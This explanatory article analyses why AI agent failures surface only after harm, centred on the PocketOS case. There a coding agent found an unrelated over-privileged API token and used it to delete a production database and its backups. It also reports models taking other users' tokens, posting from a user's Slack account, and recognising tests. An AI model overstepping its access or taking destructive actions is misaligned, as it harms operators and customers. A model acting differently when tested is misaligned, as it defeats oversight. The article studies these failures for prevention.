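# Why teams discover AI agent failures after incidents, and how they can find them earlier

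## Agents, failure modes and the stages at which a failure can be found

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools, for example to run code or call an online service. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and manage computer systems. The teams that build or adopt agents often learn how an agent can fail only after it has failed in real use. Practices for finding failures earlier range from hazard analysis at the design stage to rehearsals before release. Which practice would have helped depends on why the team didn't find the failure sooner. An incident at the software company PocketOS in April 2026 illustrates each of the main reasons.

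### The PocketOS incident

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to handle reservations, payments and customer records. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page dates the event to Friday, 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. There are two first-hand accounts. The founder of PocketOS, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X on 25 April. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published on 28 April, gives the version of Railway, the company that hosted the database.

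According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment where developers try out changes, when its login details did not match the ones the system expected. It tried to fix this credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk) at Railway. This required an API token, which works as a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the account. The agent deleted the volume with a single request, which Crane says took nine seconds. Railway's interface for programs had no confirmation step. The volume held the production database, and deleting it also deleted the attached backups.

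Crane does not state how long the service was down. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026) reports that systems were offline for more than 30 hours, and *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, gives a 30-hour outage. Crane wrote only that, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and its customers were working again, with large gaps. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

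Accounts of the recovery differ too, mostly because some writers relied only on Crane's first post. Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduced a post in which Crane confirmed the recovery. Mason Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News his team had restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Crane and Railway both had direct knowledge and agree that the data was recovered, so their account is more reliable than the others. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reported a partial restoration, and Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of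 data. As late as August, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such systems, described the backups as unrecoverable.

### What the terms mean

Production is live use with real users, data or outside systems, as opposed to development and testing. PocketOS kept staging and production separate, but the token worked in both.

A failure mode is a specific way in which a system can go wrong, described so that people can recognise it again. "The agent deleted the database" describes an outcome, and it would not help a company that has no database. A more useful description is that an agent without the access to finish its task finds a stronger credential and uses it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for giving agents their own hardware-bound credentials, draws four classes of failure from five documented incidents:

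- The agent can read credentials that lie within its reach, and these work from anywhere.
- The safeguards run inside the agent that they are supposed to restrain.
- A credential permits far more than the task requires, and for far longer.
- The service cannot tell the agent's actions from those of its human user.

All four fit PocketOS. Abdelwahab confirms the last one, saying that Railway's interface processed the request exactly as it would have processed one from an engineer's command line or an automated script.

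An incident is an event in which an agent caused harm or took an action its operators had not authorised, including during internal tests that reached real systems. The PocketOS deletion meets both criteria. The OECD's monitor, which separates incidents from hazards, also classes it as an incident because it directly harmed the company and its customers. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If Railway had held the request for approval and Crane had refused it, PocketOS would have had a near miss and a strong hint that something was wrong with its token. An event can be both an incident and a near miss, for example when an agent uses a credential without permission but breaks nothing.

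### Five stages at which a failure can come to light

The earliest stage is design, before anyone builds the system or connects the agent to anything real. Someone could have found the PocketOS failure at this stage, without running an agent, by listing the credentials on the developer's machine, asking what each one permitted, and checking where the backups were. Formal hazard analysis is a systematic way to ask such questions. The answer about backups was public, in a page of Railway's documentation called *Backups*, which included the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." The answer about the token was harder to get. Crane complains that Railway gave no warning of what the token could do when PocketOS created it, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process did not make the choice of access level obvious.

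In testing, a team runs the agent against a copy of the system that contains nothing valuable. The relevant test gives the agent an awkward task and leaves a stronger credential where the agent can find it. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), an experiment from November, calls this hazard "found higher-privileged credential" and tests it with a prompt about a staging log that is no longer in use. A small company could build a similar set-up, which is a plain loop in which the model can run statements, list the objects in the database and report back, with a limit of 15 turns and ten minutes.

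The next stage is staged release, in which the team gives the system to a few users first, or gives it narrow permissions and widens them later. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, the model that PocketOS used. The model's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability document released with it in February, reports on a period of internal use by staff. In one case an employee asked the model to make a pull request (a proposed code change) on GitHub, for which it had no login. The model searched an internal system, found a misplaced access token that it knew belonged to another user, and used that instead of asking for a login. In another case it found a token for the chat service Slack and posted a question in a public channel from its user's account.

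Monitoring can catch a failure during live use, before it causes harm. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automated systems that track an agent's behaviour in real time, flag anomalies, and either stop the agent or call in a person. During its internal pilot, Anthropic had another model review about 10% of the new model's actions, and this also revealed that the new model was aggressively acquiring tokens. At PocketOS, a monitor would have had to react when the agent started looking through unrelated files for a credential, because reacting after the deletion request had gone out would have been too late.

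The last stage is harm, and that is where PocketOS found out.

### Three causes of late discovery

A failure reaches the last stage because nobody thought of it, because somebody thought of it but nobody tested for it, or because somebody noticed it but nobody acted. The reason matters because a team that already has an unfixed fault on its list gains little from another session of imagining faults. In the PocketOS case, the reason differs by organisation.

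The decisive fact for PocketOS was that a token for domain work could delete production volumes. Crane writes that the company had no idea of this and would never have stored the token had it known. He wrote this after the incident and has an interest in saying it, but Railway's admission about its token process makes his account plausible.

The agent's instructions told it never to run destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked (git is the tool programmers use to track versions of code), so someone had anticipated the general risk of destructive actions. Crane mentions no test of whether the agent followed such rules when it was stuck, or whether it would apply a rule about git to a hosting service.

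Railway's testing also had gaps. Crane quotes Cooper's first reaction on X as "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this". Evals are automated tests of an AI system's behaviour. Abdelwahab describes a harness for running such tests on Railway's own agent, which works through a fixed set of tools and stages destructive operations for a person to review. Cursor's agent used none of those tools and called an old programming interface directly, so tests of Railway's agent could not have covered it. It is unclear whether Cooper meant those tests.

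Anthropic had come closer. On 7 April, 17 days before the deletion, it published results from a test of destructive actions in simulated production, in the system card for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. The test puts a model partway through a task that is hard to finish without side effects, under time pressure and with no human to consult, while a second model makes up the results of its tool calls. Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time, and Anthropic ran the same test on Opus 4.6. A companion test cut real coding sessions just before a destructive step and let each model choose the next action. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a commentary on the card, interprets the chart of results as showing that Opus 4.6 made destructive choices in 40–48% of cases. Anthropic had picked those sessions because something went wrong in them, so the figure doesn't measure how often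 this happens in ordinary use, but it does show that Anthropic knew of the general behaviour and was measuring it. No public source describes a test that combined this behaviour with a real hosting account and a forgotten token.

The clearest evidence that a fault was already known comes from Railway. On 13 April, a customer trying to repair a database deleted the wrong volume with the same command that Cursor's agent used eleven days later. The customer's post on Railway's forum, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), asked whether any copy survived and did not mention an agent. An employee replied that deletions made through the dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours, but that the programming interface "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately". Railway therefore knew that the interface lacked a safeguard its dashboard had, and that a customer had just lost production data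 as a result. It made these deletions reversible too within days of the PocketOS incident, and its changelog entry of 1 May, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), attributes the change to the agent's deletion. Cooper told ABC News that the further improvements under discussion with Crane were already in development before the incident. No public source shows whether anyone at Railway had considered this fix and postponed it, or whether the forum reply never reached the people who could have made the fix.

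Anthropic recorded the token behaviour in February. It judged that none of its findings should affect the release, but it did change Claude Code, its own coding product, to curb the model's excess initiative. PocketOS, however, was using Cursor, which a different company makes.

Three companies each knew a different part of this failure. PocketOS knew which files its agent could read, Railway knew that the command took effect at once, and Anthropic knew that the model sometimes took credentials without permission. A search for failure modes inside any one of these companies would have started without some of this information.

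Several points remain open because nobody has published the agent's logs. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) lists the evidence an insurer would need after such a loss: retained prompts, traces of tool calls, credential access logs, the state of the backups and records of approvals. Without these, an outsider cannot establish what the task was, whether a person approved the command or had switched approvals off, or which of Cursor's protections were active. When Crane asked the agent for its reasons, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only. Much of the press treated this as a confession, but a language model's later explanation of its own action is newly generated text and may not match what produced the action. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised caution for this reason. The fault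 in the access arrangements is better established because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, anyone can test directly whether one credential reaches things that ought to fail separately.

### Why late discovery costs more with agents

A person usually reads a chatbot's answer before anything happens, and can catch an error then. An agent carries out the action itself, so an error can take effect before anyone checks it. According to Partnership on AI, the need for early detection depends on the stakes of an agent's actions, whether they can be reversed, and how freely the agent can choose and combine tools. It lists deleting or overwriting data among irreversible actions.

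Most agent actions are far less dangerous than this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, single uses of a tool by a model, from its customers' traffic. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model made these judgements, some of the traffic was probably simulated, and the company could not see all of its customers' safeguards. Still, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions, and a team that discovers a failure mode through one of them cannot undo that action.

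People also approve fewer individual actions as they get used to an agent. In the same study, new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users, which suggests that they were still watching. Interrupting works when an agent goes wrong over several minutes, but it offers little protection against a single request that does damage in seconds.

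Whether an action can be undone depends as much on the surrounding system as on the action. Railway's dashboard would have allowed 48 hours to undo the same deletion. The deletion seemed permanent to Crane because it was made through the programming interface, and the command also made his backups look unavailable on screen. The off-site copies that rescued PocketOS existed throughout, but he did not know about them while he rebuilt his customers' bookings by hand.

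## What incident records show about when failures are found

No one stopped the PocketOS deletion at any earlier stage, but one case cannot show how often that happens. Researchers published at least six collections of incident records in 2026. These contain evidence about how long failures go unnoticed and who eventually notices them, but because of how people compile such records, none gives the share of failures that teams catch at the design stage.

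### Eight weeks in one system

The most detailed record covers a single agent system. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents in a personal assistant that Wu designed and operates. The assistant has been in continuous use since early March 2026. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs, draws on more than 1,100 stored notes, and sends summaries and answers through WhatsApp and Discord. The incidents occurred between 9 April and 2 June, and Wu wrote a full postmortem for each one (an analysis of its causes and the changes that follow).

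All 22 were silent failures, in which every automated indicator reports that the system is healthy. In one of them, the assistant sent its user a confident analysis of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face that had never happened. The system had 4,286 unit tests, which each check one piece of code, and 827 automated checks of its settings and rules. These reported no problem through most of the incidents. But the totals are from the end of the study, and Wu added some of the checks in response to the incidents, so fewer were in place during the earliest failures.

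Partway through, Wu audited the automated checks against the first 15 incidents. The checks that existed before each incident would have fully prevented none of the 15 and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, they missed the failure because its cause lay in a dimension that nobody had thought to check. Wu rated the checks added afterwards as at least half effective against the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15 cases.

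The count of zero prevented failures is less informative than it looks. An incident was included among the 22 only if the automated indicators had missed it, so an audit of those indicators was almost bound to find that they had prevented nothing. The 12 out of 15 is more useful because it concerns why failures were missed. Nobody had conceived of those 12 failures, so running the existing checks more diligently would not have helped.

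The system had often produced some trace of the problem. Wu counted at least 28 occasions across the 22 incidents when an error signal existed somewhere but never reached a person in a form they could act on. In one case, a component ran in the wrong mode for five days because nobody saw the log message recording it.

People found about 70% of the failures by reading the assistant's output and noticing something odd, such as a digest that looked shallow or a missing analysis from the previous day. Wu set aside 30 minutes a week for this reading, with no coding allowed, and it kept finding more than the automated checks did. Other failures appeared only on the Mac that hosts the live system, after the code had worked on the more permissive Linux set-up used for development. Wu describes these shares as qualitative and warns that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator. Where nobody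 reads the output closely, the same failures would presumably go unnoticed for longer.

Wu reports that failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the assistant wrote notes into a file reserved for control signals, and the user received no replies after that. The 60-day case was a failing backup to an external disk. The paper also describes a nine-hour outage that three alarms failed to report, which is shorter than the stated minimum. Elsewhere it calls the 60 days an investigation, and Wu spent several weeks of that time rejecting six explanations in turn, so for part of the 60 days Wu knew of the fault but did not understand it.

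The incidents come from one system on one computer with one human operator. Wu classified them with Anthropic's Claude, an AI that also co-wrote the postmortems and drafted the paper, and no independent coder repeated the work. The postmortems are public, so outsiders can check the classification. However, the collection omits any failure that was still undetected in June, so the longest delays before discovery may well exceed 60 days.

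### What larger collections add

Five other collections cover many more systems in less detail. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues public disclosures about agents, including weaknesses that researchers demonstrated without harming anyone. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers breakdowns between agents and the people around them. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) covers systems that join several AI components, such as a document search and a language model. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) classifies a smaller set of failures to test a scheme for governing agents in companies. The largest collection, *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026), examines faults that developers recorded and fixed in software projects.

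| Collection | Size and origin | What an entry needs | Evidence about timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 records, merged from 602 candidates found through 17 source channels | A public source and a supporting quotation | How the event became public, and whether it harmed anyone |
| Wang and colleagues | 695 incidents, selected from 3,754 entries in two public databases | A real failure or harm in people's dealings with a deployed agent | Whether people noticed an error before it had further effects |
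| Paul and Nandy | 150 incidents: 97 from open-source projects, 53 from companies | A documented root cause, plus an effect on users or an alert to on-call staff | Time to detection |
| Telukunta and colleagues | 62 incidents: 35 from the AI Incident Database, 26 from company postmortems and researchers' disclosures, 1 from an MIT repository | An agent that plans and uses tools, and an account that explains the mechanism | None directly |
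| Shah and colleagues | 13,602 items from 40 code repositories, 385 of them analysed by hand | A closed issue or merged code change that concerns a fault | None |

Paul and Nandy give the clearest figures on timing. In 51% of their incidents, the system kept producing wrong output that passed every health check. These failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The 4.2-day average excludes failures that nobody detected. Their evidence, from 12 open-source projects and a small number of companies, supports Wu's finding that silent failures last for days.

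Wang and colleagues found 152 incidents in which nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. In 114 of these, the user was directing the work or taking part at each step, so a person's presence does not guarantee detection. The collection is not limited to agents and includes many chatbots. It also includes little information about what happened before the last moments of each incident. The PocketOS deletion is labeled "no timely intervention" because nobody could have reacted within nine seconds. That label is accurate, but it doesn't reflect that a Railway customer had lost a volume to the same command eleven days earlier.

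Of the registry's 487 records, 285 are research demonstrations or weaknesses that somebody reported to the vendor, and only five of those involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues show that such proportions depend strongly on who publishes, so we cannot conclude from these counts that people find more than half of all agent failures before they hurt anyone. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 24% involved real harm. That share rises to 31% without the records from one prolific research website, and to 40% without those from the ten largest sources. Many of the reported weaknesses were also in products already on the market, so people found them before they caused harm but long after the design stage.

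The 62 incidents in the CASE study also don't show what better design would have caught. Telukunta and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest of four layers of control that would have stopped it if that layer had worked properly. The layers run from the individual agent, through groups of agents and human supervision, to operations. "Earliest" refers to the order of the layers, not the date of discovery. Telukunta and colleagues placed 52 of the 62 failures in the individual-agent layer, and they acknowledge that their rule favors that layer. AI models did the initial coding, and the first author settled their disagreements. When a model from a second company repeated the coding, resolving the new disagreements increased the collection from 50 incidents to 62, which suggests that it is uncertain which incidents belong in the collection.

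Software repositories come closest to capturing failures that did no harm, because developers also record faults they run into while building. But Shah and colleagues coded the type, symptoms and cause of each fault, not the stage at which someone found it. The total of 13,602 is also uncertain, because a language model decided which items concerned faults, and it agreed with the researchers on about 85% of a sample of 68. The study included only closed issues and merged changes, so it left out open reports, which is where one would look for known but unfixed faults.

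### Why the design-stage share is missing

The share of failures found at design is the number teams found at design divided by the sum of that number and the number that surfaced later. Incident collections contain some of the later failures and almost none of those found at design.

Suppose the public record holds ten failures of one company's agents. The company's engineers may have found and removed 90 others at design, which would mean they caught 90% of the failures, or they may have found none. The record would be the same in both cases, so we can't use it to work out what share of failures they caught at design.

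A failure prevented by design usually leaves no incident to report, and the rules for including incidents in a collection often exclude any traces that remain. Wang and colleagues rejected 52 candidates because the agent had caused no failure or harm. That was reasonable for a study of breakdowns in use, but it means their collection cannot contain failures that someone prevented. Paul and Nandy included only incidents that affected users or alerted on-call staff. Wu deliberately searched for failures by staging 16 destructive scenarios, six of them aimed at suspected blind spots. The first run exposed gaps in the system's checks, which Wu then closed. Those gaps are not among the 22 incidents counted for the system.

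Later failures are also disclosed incompletely and unevenly. Kumar and colleagues observe that vendors with mature disclosure programmes become more visible, while "controls that hold are seldom reported". A careful company can therefore look worse than a secretive one. For 390 of their 487 records, the sources do not establish how any safeguard performed. Kumar and colleagues declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells agent-security products. Telukunta and colleagues add that public data favours spectacular failures over silent ones, and Wang and colleagues note that failures caught inside organisations rarely appear.

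Wang and colleagues checked 280 database entries that their search had passed over and found 23 more that qualified. At that rate, they missed over 200 in the two databases. A better search could find those, but it would help only a little because it could not find events that nobody disclosed or failures that never happened.

### Why "it was foreseeable" is weak evidence

Knowing how an incident turned out changes people's judgment of whether the team should have seen it coming, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Asking that question of each incident is therefore not a reliable way to make up for the missing data.

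*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) tested the effect by giving students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage described the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, including strengths and weaknesses on both sides. The students considered four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read it with a final sentence stating how the war had ended, and the ending was different for each group. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

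Students who had read that the British won gave a British victory an average probability of 57.2%, compared with 33.8% among students who did not know the ending. The effect also appeared when the reported ending was false. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those not told the ending. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four different events, and students rated the reported outcome as more likely in all 24 comparisons. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points and roughly doubled the odds.

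The outcome students believed also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one version of the experiment, students rated this detail 5.78 out of 7 for relevance if they believed that the British had won, and 4.11 if they believed that the Gurkhas had. Similarly, people reading about PocketOS may see the forgotten token as the most important file on the machine, even though it was one file among many before the deletion.

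In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it, but they still overestimated what they would have known. In a third, people overestimated what others had known at the time.

Later evidence for hindsight bias is mixed but mostly supportive. The entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* in FORRT's online record of replications lists one successful replication, with 890 participants and a moderate effect, and two failed ones. The two failures may come from the same data, since both added the same question about depressive symptoms. In a newer experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, estimates averaged about 61% under hindsight instructions and 50% under foresight instructions. People who gave a hindsight estimate first were able to lower it when asked for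 a foresight estimate, which suggests that the wording of the question matters and that the bias can sometimes be corrected.

In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them, the reverse of the usual effect. But their memory of what they had expected still moved towards what had happened. So engineers who judge after an incident whether it was foreseeable can err in either direction, and their memory of what they expected is a poor way to correct the error.

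These experiments are also a limited guide to engineering. Fischhoff's students judged events they had never heard of, and before hearing the result they gave the outcomes average probabilities between 6% and 44%. Many agent failures are probably much rarer than that per task. The experiments do not show how far an expert reviewer would misjudge such a failure, or that every claim that a failure was foreseeable is false.

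A claim that a danger was obvious needs evidence from before the incident. The case against Railway rests on a forum reply of 13 April in which an employee described the missing safeguard. But a team may have had hundreds of other warnings that came to nothing. To judge whether the team should have acted on one, a reviewer needs to see all the warnings it had at the time.

### What data would measure the share

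Measuring the share would require records that start before anything goes wrong. Each team would write a dated list of failure modes at the design stage and keep the original unchanged. It would then log every later failure, including near misses and failures found in testing. The log would cover all the projects in the study for the same period, including the uneventful ones, and count the tasks the agents carried out.

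Comparing the list with the log would distinguish the causes of late discovery. If a failure is not on the list, there is no sign that the team had thought of it. If it is listed without a test, someone had thought of it but it went untested. If it is listed with a failed test or a warning and no change followed, someone noticed the problem but the team did not act on it.

A vague entry such as "the agent may do something harmful" matches any incident and would spoil the comparison. Someone who does not know what went wrong should therefore decide before the comparison which entries are specific enough to count. An entry should also count as a failure found during design only if the team can show that the failure was real, for example by reproducing it in a copy of the system. Otherwise a team could improve its score by writing a longer list.

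The log would need details that public databases lack. Wu argues that every report should state how long a failure went undetected and who noticed it. Wang and colleagues would add the agent's level of autonomy, the number of actions since the last human input, whether a checkpoint existed, whether anyone could undo the result, and who was harmed.

A team that records when it finds each failure mode can calculate the share it found at design. If it confirmed 40 failure modes in a year and had found 25 of them at design, the share would be at most 62.5%, because the total excludes failures not yet discovered. The team still couldn't tell whether the design work had reduced harm, since some of the 25 might never have occurred in use. To find out, it would need to compare incident rates between similar projects with and without the design-stage analysis, ideally assigned at random.

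## Why tests and reviews miss failures that appear in use

A failure can appear in production even after a team has tested for it and the test has passed. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* gives three reasons why ordinary evaluations can be a poor guide to live behaviour: they cover too few situations, their inputs differ from what real users send, and models sometimes infer that they are being tested. Agents are harder still to evaluate because they take many steps and depend on many other pieces of software. More careful test design would remove some of these causes but have little effect on others.

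### Too many paths

Suppose an agent has 12 tools and a task takes eight steps, with one tool call at each step. There are 12⁸, or about 430 million, possible sequences of tools. A team that ran one test per second would need more than 13 years to try each sequence once. Those tests could still miss failures, because the same sequence can be harmless with one file name and destructive with another.

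Many of these sequences are pointless, and a model would hardly ever produce them. Testers can also aim to cover only every pair of consecutive tools. An eight-step run contains seven such pairs, so 21 well-planned runs would cover all 144 if testers could dictate the agent's choices. Those runs would expose a failure that occurs whenever one particular tool follows another, but they could easily miss one that requires three tools in a certain order or an unusual piece of data.

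Removing tools the agent does not need can greatly reduce the number of sequences to test. Any given tool appears at least once in about 216 million of the 430 million sequences, so removing an unneeded tool that deletes storage volumes rules out all 216 million without testing. Removing a tool helps less when one of the 12 tools is a command line, which can do almost anything the computer can do. The agent at PocketOS needed no special tool for deleting volumes, because it could write the request itself. In such a system, it is more useful to limit what the agent's credentials permit.

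### Rare failures

An agent can handle the same task well many times and then fail, partly because language models usually generate text with some randomness. Suppose a failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on each run, and that the runs are independent. A team that does 500 test runs before release has about a 5% chance of seeing the failure (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰). If users then start 50,000 runs, the failure is more than 99% likely to appear at least once (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰), and the expected number of occurrences is five.

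A set of tests with no failures puts an approximate upper limit on the true failure rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers reject any rate that would produce no failures less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate they can't reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean about 150 failures in 50,000 live runs.

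| Number of runs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure at least once | Highest rate still plausible if no run fails |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 95.0% | 0.01% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 0.006% |

All this assumes that the test runs are a random sample of the conditions in live use. Testers can find a failure in fewer runs if they know what triggers it. Suppose the agent can reach a stronger credential in one run out of 1,000, and misuses it in one out of ten such runs. The overall rate is again 1 in 10,000, but a team that plants a credential in every test has a 99% chance of seeing the misuse within 44 runs. Design-stage analysis can suggest planting the credential. If nobody has guessed what triggers a rare failure, the numbers in the table still apply.

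### Tests built on the same mistake as the system

Running tests more times does not help when the tests and the system share the same wrong assumption. The component of Wu's assistant that ran in the wrong mode for five days could not find a registry file it needed. Its code listed three places to look, but the live installation kept the file in a fourth, so the component switched to an unfiltered mode. A related feature that should have recorded health scores never ran. The tests still passed because their sample files used the same mistaken layout.

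Another part of the assistant split a language model's answers into fields by counting lines in groups of three. When the model occasionally left out a line, every later field moved up by one place, and users received messages whose title contained the marker meant to separate entries. The developer had assumed the model would always follow the requested format, but models follow instructions only most of the time.

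Some checks tested nothing, including 67 whose code was in a field that the checking program did not read. For these, the program ran an empty instruction, found no error and recorded a pass. The problem went unnoticed for months, until Wu deliberately broke something that a new check was meant to protect and the check still passed.

Reviewers can inherit an assumption in the same way. Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* tested five AI models, which wrote code for ten common production problems and then reviewed their own work, over 3,000 trials. The reviews caught the critical fault 13% of the time. When the experimenter asked what could break in production, the models found it every time. In one example, the models called the logic sound in a function that retries a failed request after one second, then two, then four. But if a payment service goes down, all its clients wait for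 the same intervals and retry at the same times, which can keep the service from recovering.

The models explained this correctly when asked what would happen with 1,000 simultaneous clients. That question contains much of the answer, and all ten problems were well known, so the perfect score probably overstates how well the models would answer a general question about a new system. The experiment still shows that a reviewer can have the relevant knowledge and not use it.

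More design work may not expose a shared assumption, since the same people may repeat it in greater detail. Somebody has to question it, or the team has to run the code in the environment where it will be used. A trial on the actual Mac, with its own folders, could have revealed the missing registry file before anyone relied on the component.

### Failures between components

Wu's assistant went silent for 13 hours after the agent handled an alert and recorded this in the reserved file, HEARTBEAT.md, as if it were an ordinary place for notes. Any text in that file starts a routine that instructs the model to reply with a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. The gateway, which sends messages to the user, removes that acknowledgement before sending them. From then on, the model answered every message with only the acknowledgement, so the gateway delivered nothing.

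Every part of this system would have passed its own tests. The file tool wrote files, the model followed the routine, and the gateway removed the text it was supposed to remove. After a week with five incidents, Wu looked for complexity in the parts that had failed, but found that each was simple and worked correctly by itself. The failures came from combinations of parts, and even 40 scheduled jobs make 780 pairs.

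Paul and Nandy describe a similar case in a company's document search. The search used an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so a computer can compare meanings. A scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a newer embedding model, but users' questions still went through the old one. The average similarity score between questions and documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search still returned the usual number of documents, but most were poor matches. A language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days, until a user complained.

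Similar mismatches are common in agent software. Shah and colleagues analysed 385 faults by hand and found that the most frequent root cause, at 28.0%, was a data schema mismatch, where one part produced data in a form that another part did not accept.

Careful design can prevent many of these failures. Wu now blocks the agent's file tools from writing to any file with a special meaning. In a test system with six components, Paul and Nandy cut integration failures by 92% by specifying what type of data could cross each boundary and checking it while the system ran. But they chose the faults from their own list of known failure modes, so the figure is little evidence of how well this works on unfamiliar ones. A type check would also miss data that has the right form but the wrong meaning.

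Safeguards add components that can themselves cause failures. Wu built a program to keep the live system consistent with its declared settings, and it caused three incidents before Wu restricted it to observing. A design team can check the connections it knows about but cannot expect to list every combination that matters.

### Errors that turn into plausible text

As an error passes through ordinary software, it often loses detail. One of Wu's evening digests failed two days running with the message "502: Bad Gateway". The real cause was that a backup model provider's free quota had run out, but three components in a row had each discarded part of the explanation. The message was useless for repairs, though it did at least reveal that something had failed. A language model can hide even that, because it will write fluent text from whatever it receives. The false report of a crisis at Hugging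 Face came about as follows:

1. A nightly job went through about 290 notes. A language model was to extract noteworthy signals from them, and a later call to a model was to find connections between the signals.
2. Text copied from an outside source contained a malformed character. The function that packages requests to the model failed halfway through and left an incomplete request.
3. The adapter, a component that passes requests to model providers, rejected this one with error 400, the code for a bad request.
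4. The job's logging function printed the error on standard output, the same channel that carried the job's results.
5. The calling script treated everything on that channel as results, so the store of signals filled up with error messages.
6. The model in the final stage received these messages with an instruction to look for signals across different fields. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
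7. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest of insights.

Wu suggests that trouble at a platform was the most probable story to build around the vocabulary of error codes. Nobody tested that explanation, but the rest of the chain is ordinary software behaviour that an engineer can trace.

The digest looked like any other, so it would have passed a check for missing or badly formatted output. Unless they followed news about Hugging Face, readers would have had no particular reason to doubt it. In 22% of Paul and Nandy's incidents, the output also had a valid structure but the wrong meaning.

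In a similar case involving Wu's assistant, the system saved a genuine alert in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about the system's architecture. The assistant replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert and told the user to change a security setting on the Mac.

In both cases, a fixable design fault let the wrong material reach the model. For the false crisis, the most important repair was a single redirection that sent error messages to a separate channel. A reviewer could have found the fault by going through each input to a model and asking what else might arrive there.

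The model's tendency to write from bad input is much harder to remove. Wu added instructions not to make things up and treated them as the last layer of defence. Afterwards, suspect patterns of wording, such as long chains of cause and effect, became 53–92% less common in one affected job. Those figures do not measure how many false reports remained.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which can change how it behaves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published new measurements on 2 December 2026. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let people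 oversee AI systems are weakening.

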